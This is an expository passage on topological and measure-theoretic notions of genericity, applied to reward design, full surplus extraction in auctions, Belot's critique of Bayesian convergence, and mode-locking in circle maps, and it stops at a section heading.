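Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, apply finite shyness to the design of rewards. An agent decides whether to comply with a rule, for example by working hard, and a principal sees only a noisy signal of the decision. The principal commits to paying a reward r whenever the signal exceeds a threshold t. Compliance makes high signals more likely, and Patty and Penn scale the signal so that a signal of 0 is equally likely whether or not the agent complies.

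Let G₁(t) be the probability that an agent who complies has a signal below t, and G₀(t) the same probability for an agent who doesn't. Complying raises the chance of the reward by G₀(t) − G₁(t). An agent complies if the cost is at most r times this difference, so the share who comply is F(r(G₀(t) − G₁(t))), where F(c) is the proportion of agents whose cost is at most c. The difference is largest at t = 0, so a threshold of 0 maximises compliance whatever the costs are.

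A principal who cares about accuracy wants to reward everyone who complied and nobody else. The derivative of accuracy at t = 0 is (1 − 2π) times a positive number, where π is the share who comply at that threshold. The same threshold can therefore be best for both purposes only if exactly half of the agents comply.

Patty and Penn prove that, for any fixed nonzero reward and any fixed pair of signal distributions of this kind, the cost distributions that satisfy this condition are finitely shy within certain families. Each family has finitely many parameters, and averaging two sets of parameters must average the two distributions. Changing the parameters must also almost always change the proportion of agents below any given cost. In such a family, finite shyness just means zero volume in parameter space, so the theorem needs no infinite-dimensional notion. The theorem doesn't cover the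 case where the principal decides on rewards after seeing the signal. In many standard models of that case, the two goals coincide.

In their abstract, they claim more broadly that the set is finitely shy among all smooth parameterised distributions with full support. They cite the normal distributions as a family that the theorem covers, but an average of two different normal distributions is not normal. The conclusion still holds for normal costs, because half of the agents comply only when the mean cost equals r(G₀(0) − G₁(0)), which defines a line in the plane of means and standard deviations. A similar result holds for the set of all cost distributions with a density. The probe consists of multiples of the difference between two densities that put different proportions of agents below that cost. For any starting distribution, adding exactly one of these multiples makes the proportion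 1/2.

The theorem doesn't show that the two goals conflict much. Suppose the signals are normal with standard deviation 1, and with mean 1/2 for those who comply and −1/2 for those who don't. The reward is 10, and costs are normal with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 10. At the threshold that maximises compliance, 60% of agents comply and 69.1% receive the correct treatment. Lowering the threshold to −0.4 raises the share treated correctly to 70.3% and reduces compliance to 58.9%.

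## Full surplus extraction: which priors are generic?

Anderson and Zame's relative notion of size soon became part of a dispute about whether a seller in an auction can typically take everything that bidders would otherwise gain from their private information. Economists proved opposite answers, one using shy sets and the other using comeager sets.

### Side bets that leave bidders with nothing

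Suppose a seller owns a painting that is worthless to her. Ann and Bob each value it at either 10 or 40, and each knows only their own value. The seller knows neither value, but she knows the *prior*, the probability of each combination:

| | Bob's value is 10 | Bob's value is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's value is 10** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Ann's value is 40** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ann believes Bob's value is 10 with probability 0.8 if her own value is 10, and with probability 0.2 if hers is 40.

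In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so nobody gains by misstating their value. Ann gains nothing if her value is 10. If it is 40, she gains 30 when Bob's value is 10, which has probability 1/5, so her expected gain is 6. On average, the seller earns 22, although the painting is worth 28 to whoever values it more.

The seller can collect the missing 6 with side bets. To enter the auction, Ann must agree to pay 8 if Bob bids 40 and to receive 2 if Bob bids 10. If her value is 10, she expects to pay 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. If it is 40, she expects to pay 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6, which is her expected gain from the auction. The bet doesn't depend on her own bid, so she still has no reason to misstate her value. If Bob must accept the same bet on Ann's bid, the seller earns 28 on average. This is called *full surplus extraction*.

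To find the bet, the seller solves two linear equations, one for each value Ann might have, with Ann's beliefs as the coefficients. The equations have a solution for any expected gains if the matrix of beliefs, with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), is invertible. If the prior has entries a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the matrix fails to be invertible only when ad = bc, that is, when the two bidders' values are independent. These priors are the zeros of the polynomial ad − bc, so they form a null and nowhere dense set among the priors with two values per bidder.

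Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a general version in the 1980s. A bidder's *type* consists of their value and their beliefs about the other bidders. With finitely many types, extraction is possible if and only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs of the same bidder's other types (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017, *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*). When the number of types is fixed, this condition is generic if the other bidders have at least as many combinations of types as the bidder has types. If Ann has three types and Bob has two, the condition always fails, because the beliefs of each of Ann's types are a single number, the probability that Bob is his first type, and the middle one of three numbers is a weighted average of the other two.

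The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their expected gain and can bear any loss. If the probability that Bob's value matches Ann's falls from 0.8 to 0.51, the seller can still extract the full surplus. But for a painting worth at most 40, Ann must now pay about 375 if Bob bids 40, and she receives about 360 if he bids 10.

### Mixtures of priors

If extraction is typical, the theory implies that private information is usually worthless to the people who have it, and economists have treated this as a problem for the theory. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, call genericity "a gauge to evaluate the validity of the current mechanism design paradigm". Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules for auctions and similar institutions.

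Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that the Crémer–McLean result depends on fixing the number of types. They start from a necessary condition for full extraction called *beliefs determine preferences*, which requires that, with probability one, types of the same bidder with different values also have different beliefs. Suppose two types of Ann have the same beliefs but values 10 and 40. If the type with value 10 wins with probability q, the type with value 40 can imitate it and get the same chance of winning for the same expected payment. The type with value 10 must do at least as well as she would by staying away, so the type with value 40 keeps a surplus of at least 30q.

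They next assume that the family of priors under consideration is convex. If a seller could reasonably hold either of two priors, she could also be unsure which is right and hold a mixture of them. Suppose she gives probability 0.999 to the prior in the table and 0.001 to a prior where the values are independent and each combination has probability 1/4. Each type includes its beliefs, so Ann and Bob know which prior applies, and Ann has four types in the mixture. Two of these types have different values but both think Bob's two values are equally likely, so the mixture doesn't permit full extraction.

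In general, a mixture that gives positive weight to two priors satisfies the condition exactly when both priors do. If either prior violates the condition, so does the mixture, because the violating types keep a positive probability, as in the example. The converse is harder to prove, because a type from one prior might share its beliefs with a type from the other. Heifetz and Neeman prove that such types have different values only with probability zero.

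The priors satisfying the condition therefore form a *face* of the family. A face of a convex set is a convex subset that contains a mixture of two points only if it contains both of them, as an edge of a triangle does. If some prior in the family violates the condition, the face is *proper*, meaning that it is not the whole family. All priors that permit extraction lie in this face.

A proper face F is finitely shy, in the sense that Anderson and Zame defined for convex sets. The probe is the line through a prior f in F and a prior g outside it. If some shifted copy of F met this line in two points, F would contain two priors f₁ and f₂ with f₁ − f₂ = t(g − f) for some t > 0. Rearranging gives

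(f₁ + tf)/(1 + t) = (f₂ + tg)/(1 + t).

The left side is a mixture of two members of F, so it lies in F. The right side is a mixture of f₂ and g, so g must also lie in F, which is a contradiction. Each shifted copy of F therefore meets the line in at most one point, which has length zero.

The argument applies to the priors on the *universal type space*, which contains every possible type. A type consists of a bidder's value, beliefs about the others' values, beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. The argument doesn't apply to the Crémer–McLean setting, which fixes the number of types per bidder, because a mixture of two priors with two types per bidder can have four.

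Averaging two tables entry by entry keeps the number of types fixed, but it represents a different situation from Heifetz and Neeman's mixture. The average of the table above and its mirror image (0.1 and 0.4 in the first row, 0.4 and 0.1 in the second) has 1/4 in every cell, so two priors that permit full extraction average to one that doesn't. Under this average, Ann and Bob share the seller's uncertainty about which table applies. In Heifetz and Neeman's mixture of the same two tables, only the seller is uncertain. Ann then has four types whose beliefs are linearly independent, so the seller can extract the full surplus.

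The face argument is about exact extraction, and the shortfall may be tiny. In the model with independent values, the painting is worth 32.5 on average to whoever values it more. The seller does best by refusing to sell for less than 40, which earns her 30 on average. In the mixture with weight 0.001 on this model, she falls short of full extraction by only 0.0025 on average. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture, but could not prove, that for small ε neither the set of priors that let the seller extract a share 1 − ε of the surplus nor its complement is shy.

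### Small changes in beliefs

Chen and Xiong also study priors on the universal type space, but they prove the opposite result, that the priors permitting full extraction are generic in the weak* topology. Full extraction here means that for every ε > 0 some auction extracts all but ε of the expected surplus. Two priors are close in the weak* topology if we can turn one into the other by moving most of the probability a short distance, to types with similar values and beliefs.

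These priors are dense because we can approximate any prior by one with finitely many types, then adjust the beliefs slightly to satisfy the Crémer–McLean condition. In the mixture above, the two problematic types both assign probability 0.5 to each of Bob's two values. We can change the probability that Bob's value is 10 to 0.51 for one type and 0.49 for the other, with matching changes for Bob. The new prior is close to the old one, and the seller can now extract the full surplus with the bets of about 360 and 375 when the second model applies.

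Gizatulina and Hellwig summarise the rest of the proof. The seller starts from an extraction prior with finitely many types, extends the payment rule continuously to all other types, and lowers every payment slightly. Types close to the original ones still accept, and the remaining types, who might refuse, have low probability under any nearby prior. So for each ε, the priors that allow extraction of all but ε contain an open dense set. Intersecting these sets for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gives a comeager set. But the neighbourhoods can be very small. In the example with probability 0.51, lowering each bidder's payment by 1 keeps every type willing to take part only if their beliefs are within about 0.0013 of what the seller expects.

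The two theorems are compatible because a set can be both comeager and shy, as is the set of curves whose integral is a Liouville number. Heifetz and Neeman note that the priors satisfying their condition and the priors violating it are both dense in the weak topology.

Whether full extraction is generic also depends on the topology. Chen and Xiong's *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* (2013) proves that it remains generic in a finer topology that also requires the sets of possible types to be close. Under the *total variation* distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any set, the priors that don't permit full extraction are generic instead. The proof uses a prior in which one bidder's value is 1 or 1/2, with the same beliefs in both cases, and the other bidder's value is 0. Mixing this prior into any other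 with weight 1/n moves the other prior by at most 1/n. The priors that give its types positive probability therefore form an open, dense set, and none of them permits full extraction.

Under total variation, even changing a belief from 0.5 to 0.51 replaces one type with another, so the model with independent values and its adjusted version are at the maximum distance of 1. Chen and Xiong also show that every prior is isolated under this distance if we consider only priors that have finitely many types and are not mixtures of priors with different sets of possible types. A property is then generic only if every such prior has it.

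### Varying the beliefs instead of the prior

Gizatulina and Hellwig fix a set of types and vary the function that assigns beliefs to them. In earlier work, they showed that beliefs generically determine preferences when type spaces are finite-dimensional (Gizatulina and Hellwig 2014). The idea comes from the theorem that a generic continuous curve in three-dimensional space doesn't cross itself. If no two types have the same beliefs, anyone who knows a bidder's beliefs can infer the bidder's value.

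Extraction from a continuum of types requires the stronger condition that no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) prove that this condition also holds for a comeager set of continuous belief functions. The theorem covers many topologies on beliefs, including weak convergence and total variation, but only if the other bidders have infinitely many types. If they have finitely many, beliefs lie in a finite-dimensional space, and the condition fails on an open set of belief functions.

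This version of extraction is also stronger than Chen and Xiong's, because the seller must take almost all the surplus from each type, not just on average. In Chen and Xiong's proof, the seller can shut out a few unusual types. That is impossible for something like a public park, which nobody can be kept out of.

Gizatulina and Hellwig object that Heifetz and Neeman assume a family of priors that includes at least one prior without the required property. They argue that such families are topologically rare among families with given type spaces. This objection seems weak when the family is meant to contain every plausible prior, since it would then include priors with independent values, a standard assumption in auction theory.

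Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, study a seller who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set and wants rules that work for every belief in that set. They find that full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible. Suppose the probability Ann gives to Bob's value being 10 is between 0.4 and 0.6 if her own value is 10, and between 0.45 and 0.65 if it is 40. These ranges still overlap after any small change, and wherever they overlap, the type with value 40 can profit by imitating the type with value 10. Ranges that are far apart also stay apart after small changes.

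The verdicts so far are:

| What varies | Notion of size | Full extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Priors with a fixed number of types, equal for two bidders | Volume or category | Typical (Crémer and McLean) |
| Priors on the universal type space | Finite shyness | Negligible (Heifetz and Neeman) |
| Priors on the universal type space | Category, weak* topology | Typical (Chen and Xiong) |
| Priors on the universal type space | Category, total variation | Negligible (Chen and Xiong) |
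| Continuous belief functions | Category, uniform distance | Typical (Gizatulina and Hellwig) |
| Sets of possible beliefs | Genericity relative to sets of beliefs | Neither (Lopomo and colleagues) |

### What a real seller would need

Neither theorem about the universal type space gives the probability that a seller faces a prior permitting extraction. Stinchcombe's results on prevalence show that a distribution over an infinite-dimensional space can assign probability one to a shy set or zero to a comeager set.

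The two notions describe different kinds of small change. Heifetz and Neeman's probe adds some weight on a model in which beliefs don't reveal values. If that weight is drawn at random from a distribution with a density, full extraction fails with probability one. Chen and Xiong's topology allows small changes in the beliefs themselves, which can make indistinguishable types distinguishable. A seller might face both kinds of uncertainty, and neither theorem shows which matters more.

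Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but they think this is because sellers don't know bidders' beliefs precisely enough, not because suitable beliefs are exceptional.

The painting example shows how much this matters, even between two priors that both satisfy the Crémer–McLean condition. Suppose the seller's estimate of each type's beliefs may be wrong by 0.01. With the original table, lowering each bidder's payment by 0.4 keeps every type willing to take part, and if the estimate is right, she earns 27.2 of the available 28. When the probability of matching values is 0.51, she has to lower each payment by 7.65 to allow for the same error. If the estimate is right, she then earns about 17.05 of the available 32.35, which is less than the 17.65 from a second-price auction without bets and far less than the 29.8 from refusing to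 sell below 40.

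## Bayesian convergence and the charge of orgulity

The sellers and bidders in the previous section had fixed beliefs. A *Bayesian* agent starts with a prior probability distribution over everything she might observe and updates it by conditioning. After each observation, she discards the possibilities it rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. She can prove that her beliefs will converge to the truth with probability one according to her own prior. The philosopher Gordon Belot argues that this confidence is a defect of Bayesianism, because the cases where her beliefs fail to converge to the truth can form a comeager set.

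### Lévy's theorem

Suppose the agent watches an endless series of coin tosses. Call the sequence of results a *stream*, and let H be a hypothesis about the whole stream, such as that only finitely many tosses land heads. Her *credence* in H is the probability she gives it after seeing the tosses so far. Paul Lévy proved in 1937 that, with probability one by her own prior, her credence converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

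To prove this, choose a small ε > 0. For some N, there is an event E that depends only on the first N tosses and matches H except with probability at most ε. Let D be the event that exactly one of E and H occurs. From toss N on, the agent knows whether E occurred, so her credence in H differs from the truth value of E (1 if E occurred, 0 if not) by at most her credence in D.

Her credence in D is unlikely ever to exceed √ε. We can group the streams where it does by the opening at which this first happens, and let q be the total probability of the groups. Conditional on each group, D has probability above √ε, so D has probability at least q√ε. Since D has probability at most ε, q is at most √ε. So, with probability at least 1 − ε − √ε, her credence in H stays within √ε of the correct value from toss N on. We can make ε as small as we like, so the probability that she fails to converge is zero.

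The choice of E and the sum over groups both rely on *countable additivity*, which means that the probability of the union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities.

Leonard Savage and others used results of this kind to defend Bayesianism against the charge that priors are too subjective. But the probability in the theorem is the agent's own, so an agent who is certain from the start that a coin lands heads one time in three is also certain that she will converge to the truth about it.

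### A stream that defeats an agent

Suppose the question is whether the stream has only finitely many heads. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin tossed forever. She gives the other 1/2 to a process whose tosses are fair up to a cutoff and all tails after it. The cutoff is at toss k with probability 1/2^(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

If she has seen n tosses and the last head was at toss m (with m = 0 if there were none), Bayes' rule gives odds of

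(2/3)·2^(n−2m) + (1/3)·2^(−n)

to 1 in favour of finitely many heads. After the first toss, this exceeds 1 exactly when the current run of tails is longer than m. We can therefore make her change her mind by alternating long runs of tails with single heads:

| Added to the stream | Tosses so far | Credence in finitely many heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 33% |
| 2 tails | 3 | 58% |
| 1 head | 4 | 6% |
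| 5 tails | 9 | 57% |
| 1 head | 10 | 0.1% |
| 11 tails | 21 | 57% |

If this goes on forever, with heads at tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, the stream has infinitely many heads, but her credence that it has only finitely many rises above 1/2 infinitely often. With ten more tails in each run, her credence would rise above 99.9% every time.

The set of streams that make her switch sides forever is comeager. Any finite opening can be continued with a head, a run of tails longer than everything before it, and another head. So for each k, the streams that make her switch at least k times form an open dense set, and the intersection of these sets is comeager.

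She gives this set probability zero, as Lévy's theorem requires. If the coin is fair, the probability that a head at toss m is followed by m + 1 tails is at most 1/2^(m+1). The probability that this happens for any head after toss N is therefore at most 1/2^(N+1), which shrinks to zero as N grows. If there are finitely many heads, she stops switching after the last one.

### Belot's argument

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers any countable dense set R of streams, such as the periodic ones, and asks whether the true stream belongs to R. (*Orgulity* is an old word for pride.) His argument has four premises:

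1. An agent can reasonably be *open-minded* about R, meaning that, whatever she has seen, some further tosses would raise her credence in R to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2.
2. For every open-minded agent, the streams on which she fails to converge to the truth about R form a comeager set.
3. Bayesianism requires her to give this *failure set* probability zero.
4. It's reasonable to think that one might fail when failure is typical, and a comeager set is typical.

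Bayesianism therefore forbids a reasonable kind of modesty and, in Belot's words, makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

The second premise follows by the method used in the example. If the agent is open-minded, then after any opening some further tosses would raise her credence to at least 1/2, and some tosses after those would lower it below 1/2 again. Repeating these two steps forever builds a stream on which she never settles.

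Belot's complaint is that a Bayesian must be certain she won't fail, not that she fails, since any method of guessing whose guess further data can always reverse also fails on a comeager set. Changing her prior doesn't help, because the failure set of every prior is dense. If, after some opening, no further data can move her credence across 1/2, she is wrong about some streams with that opening, because some of them are in R and others are not. If her failure set is countable, she can stop failing on its members by moving a little probability onto them, but the new prior will fail on other streams.

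A Bayesian could try to dismiss the failing streams as sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that the world is an illusion. Belot replies that this description is strange, because in this problem observation eventually rules out every false stream.

She could instead reject the first premise and forbid open-minded priors. Belot's counterexample is a second-by-second record of which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is nearer to Saturn. An astronomer who thinks the motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic has no reason to expect that a finite record will settle the matter for good. Forecasting raises the same difficulty for every prior, open-minded or not. Suppose it snows on exactly the days when a forecaster gives snow a probability below 1/2. Her forecasts are then badly wrong on average, both on days when she expected snow and on days when she didn't. A Bayesian forecaster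 gives probability zero to such a mismatch, although the set of records that produce one is comeager.

### Is modesty required or only permitted?

The fourth premise is the most contested. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues interpret it as requiring that no meager set be given probability 1. They reject both this requirement and a stronger version, which requires giving every meager set probability 0.

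Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that neither requirement is plausible. The prior for a fair coin gives probability 1 to the streams where the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, which form a meager set. Every countably additive prior on streams gives probability 1 to some meager set, so the weaker requirement would rule out all such priors. The stronger one would require everyone to be certain that the frequency of heads will swing between values near 0 and values near 1 forever.

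But Nielsen and Stewart argue that Belot only needs modesty to be permissible. They read his fourth premise as the claim that a rational agent may, in some circumstances, give positive probability to a comeager failure set. The fair coin is not an objection to this version, because the premise doesn't require anyone to be modest about the coin. No countably additive prior meets even this weaker condition.

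Simon Huttegger questions whether topology is relevant at all. According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, he argues that topology is a theory of closeness and probability a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason to expect a general principle connecting them. He also proposes describing events with a *metric Boolean algebra*, which avoids distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal. The distance between two events in such an algebra is the probability that exactly one of them occurs, and events at distance zero count as the same. The failure set has probability zero, so it counts as the same event as the impossible event.

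Lévy's theorem is then only a claim about finite data. For every ε > 0, the agent's credence after enough tosses is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − ε. In the earlier example, her credence has about a 0.06% probability of being on the wrong side of 1/2 after 20 tosses. So she can be modest about any particular time, but not about the infinite long run. Belot could object that the agent's own probabilities determine which distinctions matter in the algebra, and those probabilities are what he is criticising.

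### Giving up countable additivity

Countable additivity rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number. If all the tickets had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if they all had probability zero, the total would be zero. Bruno de Finetti thought a rational person could regard such a lottery as fair, so he required only *finite additivity*, which applies the sum rule to finitely many events at a time. Every ticket can then have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability one.

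In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) argues that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who do not require countable additivity, because they can permit an agent to doubt that she will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart defend this reply and compare Belot's argument to de Finetti's, since both are objections that a rule forbids a reasonable opinion.

The lottery can produce this kind of doubt. Suppose the agent thinks that a number N was drawn in a fair lottery over the whole numbers. With probability 1/2, the coin lands heads 90% of the time for the first N tosses and 10% of the time after that, and with probability 1/2 it is the other way round. For any number of tosses she could name, she is certain that N is larger. So if 9 of the first 10 tosses land heads, the odds are 9^8 to 1, or about 43 million to 1, that the coin started at 90%, and hence that the long-run frequency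 of heads will be 10%.

If the frequency of heads approaches 90%, she becomes certain that its limit is 10%, and vice versa. From the start, she gives probability one to becoming certain of the wrong limit. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) calls a stream *deceptive* when the agent's credence converges to certainty in a falsehood. It reports that Elga's own example, about the hypothesis that the limiting frequency is 0.9, also produces a deceptive stream with probability one. Cisewski and colleagues dispute details of Elga's example and offer a variant in which the agent's credence in this hypothesis stays at 1/2 forever.

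Cisewski and colleagues complain that Elga's agent is modest about only one hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart respond by constructing agents who give positive probability to all of their comeager failure sets:

- **Mixture.** The agent combines an ordinary prior, with weight 0.9 for instance, and a finitely additive probability that gives every comeager set probability 1 and every other event either 0 or 1. She then gives each of her comeager failure sets a probability of at least 0.1.
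- **Extension.** The agent starts from any probabilities for finite openings, such as those of a fair coin, and extends them so that every comeager set has probability 1.

Gong and colleagues object that neither agent is modest in a useful sense. In the mixture, the unusual component gives probability 1 to every initial segment of one particular stream. Once the observed tosses depart from that stream, the component's weight falls to zero and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian. She initially gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that the frequency of heads swings between values near 0 and values near 1 forever. After the first departure she gives it probability zero, even if the frequency does swing forever. The probability that she will be certain of a falsehood in this way is 0.1.

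With the extension, the agent is certain from the start that the frequency will swing forever, and no data can change her mind. If she mixes it with the original countably additive prior, giving the extension weight 0.1, her credence in the swinging hypothesis stays at 0.1 whatever she sees.

Gong and colleagues also point out that the initial modesty does not affect what the agent does later. Once she is certain of a hypothesis, she bets on it exactly as she would if she had thought failure impossible. Nielsen and Stewart can still say that they have met the argument as they state it, because it requires only that such credences be permissible. But these examples give a poor reason to want them permitted, since the agents in them learn less than ordinary Bayesians or become certain of falsehoods.

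### Which questions cause the conflict?

The conflict doesn't arise for questions that finite data always settle. Zaffora Blando shows that an agent converges to the truth about such questions on every data stream if its prior has *full support*, meaning that it gives every finite opening of a stream a positive probability.

Suppose that whenever the answer to a question is "yes", finite data eventually establish it, as with whether a head ever appears. The "yes" streams then form an open set. Finite data also settle the question on any "no" stream that has an opening shared only with other "no" streams. The remaining "no" streams form the boundary of the "yes" set, and the boundary of an open set is nowhere dense. Zaffora Blando extends the result to a wider class that includes every question an agent could decide in the limit by changing her answer finitely many times.

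For harder questions, the result depends on the prior:

| Question | Prior | Streams on which she fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the third toss heads? | Any with full support | None |
| Does a head ever appear? | Any with full support | At most the all-tails stream |
| Are there finitely many heads? | Fair coin | A countable, meager set |
| Are there finitely many heads? | The mixture with a cutoff | A comeager set |
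| Does the frequency of heads approach 1/2? | Fair coin | A comeager set |

Zaffora Blando proves that the last kind of failure is widespread. For every full-support prior that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, there is a question, no more complex than whether the stream has finitely many heads, on which the agent converges to the truth only for a meager set of streams. The question is whether the stream is random, meaning that it passes a certain family of computable tests based on her prior. She is certain that it is and never changes her mind, so she is right only on the random streams, which form a meager set.

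The third and fourth rows are awkward for Belot. An agent with the fair-coin prior is certain that there will be infinitely many heads, and no data can change her mind. Her failure set is meager, while the open-minded agent's is comeager. If the topological size of the failure set measured how modest an agent should be, this dogmatic agent would have less reason for modesty than the open-minded one.

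### Priors that lead to the wrong distribution

Statisticians had used category to study Bayesian failure long before Belot. They usually assume that each observation is an independent draw from an unknown distribution, and that the prior is a probability measure on the possible distributions. A prior is *consistent* at a distribution if, when that distribution is the true one, the agent's beliefs concentrate around it with probability one. David Freedman proved in 1963 that, with finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at a distribution exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. With infinitely many outcomes, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

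For example, suppose each observation is a positive whole number, and the true probability of k is 1/2^k. Let the j-th *truncated* distribution be the true one restricted to numbers up to j and rescaled to sum to 1. The agent gives the j-th truncated distribution probability 2^(−4^j), and gives the rest, about 94%, to a rival distribution in which k has probability (1/3)(2/3)^(k−1). The truncated distributions approach the true one, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

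After 1,000 observations, the largest number seen is typically about 10, which rules out the truncated distributions with j below 10. The remaining ones had a total prior probability of about 2^(−4^10), or 2^−1,048,576. The rival fits the data worse than the truth by a factor of only about 2^170, so the agent is almost certain of the rival. More data strengthen this mistaken belief. Seeing the number j takes about 2^j observations, and the rival then fits worse than the truth by a factor of about 2^(0.17 × 2^j), but the remaining truncated distributions had a total prior probability of only about 2^(−4^j).

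Freedman showed in 1965 that this kind of failure is generic when there are countably many outcomes. Belot reports that a comeager set of priors have full support but are consistent only at a meager set of distributions.

Stinchcombe had hoped that Freedman's result was an artefact of using category, since several of the sets in the proof are shy, but he proved a similar result for prevalence. If the true distribution gives every outcome (or every interval, when the data are real numbers) positive probability, the consistent priors form a shy set in Anderson and Zame's relative sense. The priors in a prevalent set are *erratic*, meaning that for every nonempty open set of distributions, the agent's probability for that set comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. She repeatedly becomes almost certain of very different conclusions, even though the frequencies in the data settle down.

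Stinchcombe's theorem fixes the true distribution and varies the prior. It doesn't imply that a typical prior is inconsistent at most true distributions, because Fubini's theorem can fail for shy sets. An agent with a fixed prior assigns probability zero to the set of distributions at which that prior is inconsistent, as in Belot's problem.

Unlike in Belot's problem, some priors here, such as *tail-free* priors, are consistent everywhere. A tail-free prior treats the probability of outcome 1, the share of the remaining probability that goes to outcome 2, and so on, as independent unknowns, at least from some outcome onwards. The agent then learns nothing about the relative frequencies of small outcomes from observing large ones. Stinchcombe's warning about surrounding spaces that are too large also applies to the space of all priors. The theorem is a reason to choose priors carefully, but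 it doesn't show how often Bayesian statistics goes wrong, because prevalence doesn't give the probability of choosing a prior, and a statistician can deliberately choose a tail-free one.

### Should comeager sets constrain credence?

Comeager sets of streams can be described by a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of tosses to a stream, forever. A set is comeager exactly when the second player has a strategy that forces the stream into it. So if the agent's failure set is comeager, an opponent who knows her prior and controls every second stretch of the data can always make her fail.

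This matters to someone facing such an opponent, but it gives no reason to expect failure when nobody controls the data. To make the agent with the cutoff prior keep switching sides, the opponent has to follow a head at toss 1,000 with at least 1,001 tails. A fair coin produces that run with probability 1/2^1,001.

Genericity among priors is no better a guide to what to believe. Belot cites a theorem that, for any meager set of streams, the set of priors that give it probability zero is comeager. The streams in which the frequency of heads converges form a meager set, so someone with a generic prior is certain that the frequency never converges. Few people would take this as a reason to believe that the frequency of heads for an ordinary coin never converges.

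So the fact that a set is comeager should not, by itself, raise anyone's credence in it. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to this view and say that a convincing version of Belot's argument would have to explain when and why confidence should follow topological typicality. The game suggests, as a partial answer, that it might do so when an opponent controls the data. Even then, the agent's reason for doubt would be her belief about the opponent, and she could include that belief in an ordinary prior.

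Belot is still right that a countably additive agent can't give positive probability to failing in the infinite long run. This follows from Lévy's theorem whether the failure set is comeager or contains a single stream. It seems a minor limitation, because she can still give positive probability to being wrong after any particular number of tosses, and her decisions depend only on finite data.

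## Generic and typical behaviour in dynamical systems

A *dynamical system* consists of a set of states and a rule that moves each state to the next. Claims about its typical behaviour can concern a typical rule or a typical starting state. Measure and category agree about exceptions that come from finitely many polynomial equations. But long-run behaviour depends on infinitely many steps, so they can disagree about it even when the rule is a polynomial with one parameter.

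### Circle maps

Let x be a position on a circle of length 1. The rule moves x to

x + α + (ε/2π) sin(2πx)

and drops any whole-number part. We fix ε between 0 and 1 and vary α from 0 to 1. The *rotation number* is the average distance moved per step. If ε = 0, every point moves by α, so the rotation number is irrational for almost every α and for a generic α.

If ε is positive, each rational rotation number occurs over a whole interval of α, which physicists call *mode-locking*. For example, the rotation number is 0 when some point x is fixed, which requires (ε/2π) sin(2πx) = −α. This equation has a solution whenever α is at most ε/2π. A matching interval lies just below α = 1, so the two have total length ε/π, or 0.0796 for ε = 0.25.

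Michael Herman proved that the parameters outside the interiors of all these intervals, on which the rotation number is rational, form a Cantor set of positive length. For positive ε, a rational rotation number is therefore generic, but it fails on a set of α of positive length. Vladimir Arnold had shown that the length of the Cantor set approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. Figueras, Haro and Luque (2018), in *Effective bounds for the measure of rotations*, proved that this length is between 0.860748 and 0.914161 at ε = 0.25. If we draw α uniformly, the generic behaviour therefore has a probability between 8.6% and 13.9% at that ε.

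The irrational rotations survive because fractions approximate their angles badly. To show that the map is a rotation by θ after a change of coordinates, one repeatedly solves φ(x + θ) − φ(x) = η(x) for φ, where η is known. If we write η as a sum of waves, we must divide the wave with k cycles by e^(2πikθ) − 1, which is tiny when kθ is close to a whole number. Suppose θ is *Diophantine*, meaning that for some γ > 0 and τ ≥ 1 it is at least γ/q^(τ+1) away from every fraction p/q. Then the divisors shrink no faster than a power of 1/k, while the waves of an analytic η shrink exponentially, so the sum for φ converges.

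For γ = 0.01 and τ = 2, the excluded intervals around fractions have total length at most 0.02 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.033. What remains of [0, 1] contains no interval but has length at least 0.967, like a fat Cantor set. Letting γ shrink to 0 shows that almost every number is Diophantine. But the Diophantine numbers are meager, because they exclude the Liouville numbers, which form a comeager set.

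*Genericity of mode-locking for quasiperiodically forced circle maps* (2016) proves that mode-locking holds on an open dense set, in the uniform topology, of circle maps driven by a second rotation. The proof adjusts the driving rotation, so the result mainly concerns Liouville rotations and implies nothing about Diophantine ones.

### The quadratic family

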